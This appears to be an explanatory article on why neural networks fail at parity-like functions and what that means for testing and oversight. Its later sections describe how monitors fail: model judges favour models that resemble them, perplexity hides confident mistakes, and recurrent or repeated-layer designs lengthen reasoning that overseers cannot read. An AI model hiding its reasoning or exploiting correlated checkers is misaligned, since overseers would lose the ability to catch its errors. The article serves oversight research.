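The proofs cover learners whose queries each depend on a limited number of bits. Kumar and colleagues give several reasons why gradient descent should behave like such a learner, but note that the link to statistical queries breaks down for small batches. The networks were also trained for this one purpose, so the result is about a type of data, not the weaknesses of an otherwise strong system. Still, the theory correctly predicted both what the network would miss and the error rate at which it would start to miss it, which supports the argument better than any result from Go or chess.

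### Modular structure in mathematics

A result in number theory suggests that a parity-like function is not enough to make a strong system fail. If it were, number theory should be one of the system's weakest subjects, since much of the field concerns remainders and divisibility. But in December 2026, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture with a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, as Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in "DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...". The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, and a computer checked the main theorems.

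The conjecture predicts how often a given prime divides the size of a class group, a finite object that measures how far a number system is from having unique factorisation into primes. For one common family of number systems, it predicts that 3 divides the size about 44% of the time.

This result refutes the short version of the argument but is compatible with the full one. A written proof breaks a long deduction into small steps, so the fourth premise does not hold. A proof checker also lets a system succeed even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of being correct, 500 independent attempts would include at least one correct proof 99.3% of the time, and the checker would identify it. The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether the same model could give the parity of a long string in one forward pass.

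### Hits, misses and false alarms

The table compares the predictions of both versions of the argument with the results in these cases and in several earlier ones. A hit is a failure the argument predicts, a miss is a failure it does not predict, and a false alarm is a predicted failure that does not occur.

| Case | Result | Short version | Full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim with seven heaps | Failure | Hit | Hit |
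| Toric-code checks above 10.9% errors | Failure | Hit | Hit |
| GPT-5.2 on 11000, answering at once | Failure | Hit | Unclear |
| Recurrent networks on 500-bit parity | Success | False alarm | False alarm |
| 16 terms modulo 257, with an auxiliary modulus | Success | False alarm | Correct |
| Chess position that imitates Nim, with search | Success | False alarm | Correct |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Success | False alarm | Correct |
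| Leela's mate in five | Failure | Miss | Miss |
| KataGo's rings | Failure | Miss | Miss |
| 15-puzzle one move from the solution | Failure | Miss | Miss |
| GPT-4 on ciphers with unlikely answers | Failure | Miss | Miss |

The extra premises remove three of the four false alarms but none of the misses. Researchers publish surprising failures more often than ordinary successes, so these counts are not error rates. A wider sample would probably add more misses. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys problems such as sensitivity to the order of information, undue influence from early numbers, and confusion about what other people believe. It traces these mainly to training data, architecture and human feedback, and a parity-like function would explain few of them.

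The full argument clearly predicts only two of the failures, both in networks trained from scratch for a single task. It doesn't predict the failures of KataGo, Leela or GPT-4, and GPT-5.2's error is the only one in a generally strong system that it might predict. Rarity in training better explains the failures on the rings, the nearly solved puzzle and the ciphers, while the parity argument explains failures on data that training covered evenly. Neither explains why Leela missed the mate.

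## What follows for testing, overseeing and trusting such systems

No theory yet predicts all the failures of strong systems, so people who rely on them have to find the blind spots by testing, or arrange the work so that a blind spot does little damage. Research on parity and related functions casts doubt on the common assumptions that a large random test will reveal any serious flaw, that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, that a model will seem unsure when it is wrong, and that an overseer can read how a model reached its answer.

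### Rare flaws and random tests

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer only when 20 particular bits of its input have certain values. If the bits are random, this happens once in 2^20 inputs, or about once in a million. A test of 10,000 random inputs will miss the flaw 99% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 3.1 million inputs. A flaw that depends on only three bits affects one input in eight, so 100 random inputs will almost certainly reveal it.

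An error rate of one in a million may be acceptable if each error does little harm and the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. But a service that answers ten million questions a day would make about ten such errors daily, and anyone who knew the flaw could trigger it at will. For example, dangerous rings are rare in ordinary games of Go, but KataGo's adversary could produce them in almost every game.

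A model that guesses at parity is wrong on half of all strings, so it would get 20 random strings right only about once in a million attempts. A short random test will therefore expose the failure, as long as someone thinks to test parity. Even then, an overall score can hide it. If 10 of 10,000 questions concern parity, guessing on them lowers the score by about 0.05 percentage points.

Testers can include separate sets of questions on parity, modular sums and chains of lookups. A program can generate new examples with correct answers indefinitely, so a model cannot have memorised them all. For parity, pairs of strings that differ in one bit are especially useful because their correct answers always differ. A model that gives both strings the same answer gets half of the questions right but never a whole pair. However, such questions would have missed KataGo's failures on rings of stones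 and the failures on nearly solved 15-puzzles. To find failures like these, testers need inputs that were rare in training, or a second program that searches for them.

For small inputs, testers can check every case, as Sato does to measure the zero-error horizon, but the computation required grows quickly with input size. There are about two million strings of up to 20 bits, and 268 million ways to connect eight numbered points in a graph. Sato reports a speed-up of up to ten times from using tree structures and calculating probabilities more efficiently. But each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so a tenfold speed-up extends the range by only about three bits.

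Because the horizon also depends on the prompt, Sato recommends testing several prompts for critical uses and adopting the lowest result. Tests on small cases also cannot reveal a flaw that appears only on large inputs, such as a ring of stones too big for a small board.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 0.25% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 5%. In general, when each checker misses a share p of errors and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

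p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.5, this is 2.6%, about ten times the figure for independent checkers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different language models are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

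(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also accounts for how much probability the models assign to each wrong answer. Independent models score 0, and a positive score means the models agree more than their accuracy would explain.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

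*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those.

Neither study measures errors on parity-like tasks. Goel and colleagues used a benchmark of difficult questions from 14 fields, where models might share mistakes because they learned from similar text. On parity, a shared weakness would more plausibly come from similar architectures and training methods. When two models are both wrong about parity, their agreement is also uninformative, because there are only two possible answers and both models must have given the same one.

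Adding more checkers does not help if they are all guessing. A checker that guesses the parity at random approves half of all answers, whether they are right or wrong. If ten such checkers guess independently and all have to approve, any answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through, so their approval is no evidence that it is right.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, which is a good argument for using a second model as a checker. *Ceiling of a Task* describes when this is true for a checker that answers in one forward pass. If a solution lists the running parities, each one should be the XOR of the previous one and the next bit. The checker can test all these steps in parallel and approve the solution if every step passes. Even an AC0 circuit can do this, although it cannot compute the parity of long strings.

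If a solution contains only the final answer, checking it is no easier than solving the problem, because a model that can reliably tell whether "odd" is correct for a string can also find the string's parity. A second model is therefore more useful as a checker when the first one shows its steps, provided the second has learned to check each step. For parity itself, a program that counts the 1s is a better checker than either model.

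### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Developers often compare versions of a model by perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds the correct answers. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower values are better, but the measure mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right in a share a of cases, and always gives its choice a probability of c. Its log-perplexity is

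−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99.9% confident has an average log loss of 0.692. One that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a loss of 0.673, so the much less accurate model has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) tested how well perplexity identifies the more accurate model. They trained a transformer on the parity of strings of up to 16 bits and saved a version every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably indicated a more accurate version. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The version with the highest accuracy at that length had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most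 confident.

The experiment concerns choosing between versions of a model. It does not test whether the model's confidence in a particular answer predicts that the answer is right. Transformers also tend to score close to 50% on parity when inputs are much longer than those they were trained on, and differences in accuracy between models that are nearly guessing may be mostly due to chance.

Theory also gives a reason to distrust a model's confidence in individual answers. Hahn proved that in a sufficiently smooth transformer, changing one symbol of a long input hardly changes the output. If such a model correctly assigns 99% probability to a long string being odd, it will assign almost the same probability after one bit is flipped and the string becomes even. High confidence in a correct answer for one long string therefore implies confident mistakes on every string that differs from that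 string by one bit.

Veličković and colleagues prove a similar result for copying. If a transformer of a common type confidently copies arbitrarily long prefixes of some sequence, then at large enough lengths it copies some other strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity. The model treats a string with one flipped bit like the original and gets that bit wrong, but perplexity averages over the whole string, so one mistake barely changes it. Giving the correct bit a probability of only 0.1% would add just 0.007 to the log-perplexity of a 1,000-bit copy.

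Confidence is more useful when the inputs resemble the training data. A network that is trained on a constant supply of new examples of a hidden parity, and cannot learn the rule, gets the lowest error by giving each answer a probability of 50%, so its uncertainty is an accurate warning. But KataGo and Bhatia's puzzle model were both highly confident when they made mistakes in positions that were very rare in training.

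### Steps that a model has to write down

Some tasks need more consecutive steps than a model can carry out in one forward pass. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model outputs it as a token. To solve a long enough task of this kind, a model must therefore do some of the work in its chain of thought, where an overseer can read it. Korbak and others made this argument in a 2025 position paper, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes it.

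A model's opaque serial depth is the largest number of basic operations that must happen one after another between two points where a person can read the result. Each operation combines at most two numbers. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on this depth ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

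These limits are far too high to guarantee that a model will write out its steps when it computes a parity. A tree of XORs can find the parity of 131,072 bits in 17 rounds. Written steps are strictly necessary for long strings only if the model's numerical precision is fixed, and later training can sometimes teach the model to do the computation internally.

The argument is stronger for tasks whose steps have to happen in order, such as tracking a long series of rearrangements. It still sets only an upper limit on what models can do, and real models probably fall well short of it. In tests around the start of 2026, models completed only two or three lookups from memory with any reliability. *Ceiling of a Task* also tested four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that replacing their chains of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage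 points. These models clearly depended on what they had written. But nobody knows how well a transformer could do on these problems in one pass, so a differently trained model might need fewer written steps.

A chain can also be necessary without being understandable, because the theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* hold even if no human can read it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of readable tokens. A token qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if later changes neither added new kinds of output nor made the model treat its tokens as another kind of data. Reasoning that gradually becomes garbled during training still qualifies. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because the definition lets developers calculate opaque serial depth before training starts.

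For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model stores at each position, and S is the number of tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. With 32 layers, d = 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 2,624. No open model that writes a chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly. If the 32-layer model passed its internal state directly back to itself 1,000 times without writing anything readable, its depth would rise to about 2.6 million. Training a model to do several written steps in one pass doesn't change its depth, but it gives an overseer less to read.

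Recurrent memory makes parity easy to learn, but it can also weaken this form of oversight. In an ordinary recurrent network, each step passes its internal state to the next, so the unreadable path can grow in proportion to the length of the text. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Kimi-K3, which uses a variant of DeltaNet, has a much higher depth per layer than standard transformers.

This became a public issue in September 2026, when *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Astra runs data through some of its layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI researchers said they had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several experts worried more about other companies taking the method further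 than about Astra itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out that limiting the number of repetitions per token may not be enough, because in some designs the first pass for a new token can read the results of later passes for earlier tokens. The unreadable path can then grow with the text. Public information does not show whether Astra works this way. In Baert's informal tests, which included long series of additions, subtractions and XORs, Astra could follow roughly three times as many steps without written reasoning as the other models. Astra may compute more deeply than they do, or it may use a similar depth better.

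*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) reviews the methods that overseers use, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. It concludes that these methods depend on properties of current systems that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. It recommends that developers track and report such changes, and develop other ways to examine models.

### Impossibility results as design rules

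*The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis, proposes turning theoretical limits into engineering rules. To qualify, a result must give a boundary that a designer can calculate from known properties of the system, the size of the performance drop beyond it, and an alternative to use there.

The main example is a limit on the number of reasoning steps, which Guo estimates at between 19 and 31 for 12 older transformers, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. The rule is to use written reasoning up to the limit, add repeated checks up to twice the limit, and hand longer tasks to a planning program or other tools. A formula fitted to these models gives the limit as

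2.74 · ln L · √(ln d)

With 32 layers and d = 4,096, the result is about 27 steps.

The theorem gives only a rate of growth with an unknown constant. The figure of 2.74 comes from measurements of the 12 models on three kinds of task, so it may not hold for other models or tasks. With four layers and d = 4,096, the formula gives about 11 steps, yet four-layer transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* correctly wrote out chains of 128. This need not contradict the theorem, which assumes a particular distribution of reasoning steps. But a designer cannot calculate the limit from the architecture alone, and first has to establish that the task meets this assumption.

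Other impossibility results about parity and function chains are also hard to turn into rules. The perceptron theorem comes closest to a rule, because it specifies exactly which designs fail and adding a hidden layer solves the problem. The general theorem on multi-layer transformers and chains of lookups applies only to prompts far too long for any computer to process. The statistical-query limit on hidden parities depends on how precisely the training program calculates gradients. Designers can use such theorems to help choose what to test, but they usually need measurements to decide where to set a limit.

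In Guo's example of repeated checking, each of 12 steps has a 3% chance of error, so the chance of at least one error is 31%. The theory predicts that repeated checks will reduce this to 3.2% if the attempts are independent. The measured figure was 4.7%, and Guo attributes the difference to correlated errors.

### Exact subtasks and verified ranges

Ordinary code should do exact calculations wherever possible. The largest Qwen2.5 model correctly computes 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99. On a task that required 50 such products, it would get them all right only 49% of the time, assuming independent errors. Sato warns that a model with access to a calculator may still do small sums itself, or misuse the result. Having the surrounding program run the calculation automatically, as KataGo's code does for ladders, is therefore safer than letting the model decide when to use a tool.

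Some results are easy to check even when they are hard to find. A wrong guess at a hidden parity matches the correct answer on half of all random strings, so it passes 20 new noiseless examples about one time in a million. This 50% agreement is also why gradients are uninformative. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong statement will also pass.

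When exact checks are unavailable, developers should state the range they tested. For example, Sato's multiplication result for GPT-5.2 covers whole numbers up to 126, using the December 11, 2025 version with one prompt and no tools. Larger numbers, other prompts, new model versions and different reasoning settings all require new tests.

When there are too many cases to check, testers can report how many random tests they ran and what error rate the results rule out. For example, 10,000 tests with no failures rule out an error rate above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence, for inputs drawn in the same way. The surrounding program can then send inputs outside the tested range to ordinary code or to a person.
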